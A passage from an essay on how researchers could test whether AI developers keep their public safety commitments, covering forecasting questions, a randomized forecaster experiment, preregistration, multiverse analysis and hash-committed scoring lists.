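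Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* is closer to the right design because it covers one act, with one deadline, at three companies. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had created such a committee, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not. But only 21 people made forecasts.

Other questions ask whether a company will say something. RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked how many developers would express an intention to follow the G7's code of conduct. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, 96 forecasters put the chance at 10%. These forecasts could help explain why companies make promises, but they don't show whether companies keep them.

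A research team could write its own questions and pay a panel of forecasters to answer them. It could also run an experiment that is not possible with futures markets. The team would give every forecaster the same file on a company, with the new promise added to a randomly chosen half of the copies. The difference between the two groups' Brier scores would measure the promise's incremental predictive power without a regression. The promises would have to be obscure enough that few forecasters had already heard of them.

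### Writing the plan down first

Researchers can also mislead themselves. If a team tries 45 independent measures of companies' language that have no predictive value, there is a 90% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Even an honest team may drop a measure that "didn't work", move a deadline by a month or exclude an awkward company, each time for a reason that seems sound.

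The best protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they know the outcomes. For this test, the plan would contain:

- the companies and documents the team will use
- the coding rules and the finished codes for every statement
- what counts as doing each act, and which record will settle it
- the rules for withdrawn promises and missing evidence
- the exact benchmark model
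- one main result, such as the gain in Brier score on promises due in 2027
- the size of gain that would count as useful

Zhu's study shows why researchers need to specify the main result in advance. The silent share was 64% when an account had to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, but 30% when it only had to mention the general kind of commitment. Both definitions are reasonable, and Zhu reports both. A researcher who reported only one could describe developers as secretive or fairly open, depending on which definition they chose.

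Zhu also froze the coding rules, but only after a first round of coding raised six questions about them. Zhu then settled the disputed codes while knowing the hypothesis, and all the independent checks came from language models. Later checks changed 125 of the codes that recorded whether a company had announced a change. Zhu published the rules and every revision, which lets others look for bias, but a second team that coded without knowing the hypothesis would do more to prevent it.

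Some choices will remain arguable even in a good plan. The team can run every reasonable version of the analysis and report all the results, which is called multiverse analysis. Feldkircher and colleagues point out that this shows how much the conclusions vary, but not which version the data support. It therefore works best alongside a main analysis chosen beforehand.

If a team preregisters its test by publishing the list of acts it will score, developers can see which promises will count and keep those. The team can avoid this by keeping the list private until the deadlines pass and publishing only its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. When the team releases the list, readers can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original.

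Registering a plan is of little use for promises whose outcomes are already known, so the team should fit the model to promises from 2023 to 2026 and test it on later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to move their systems to new cryptography by the end of June 2027 would be a suitable test, provided the team registers its forecast before the companies report the outcome.
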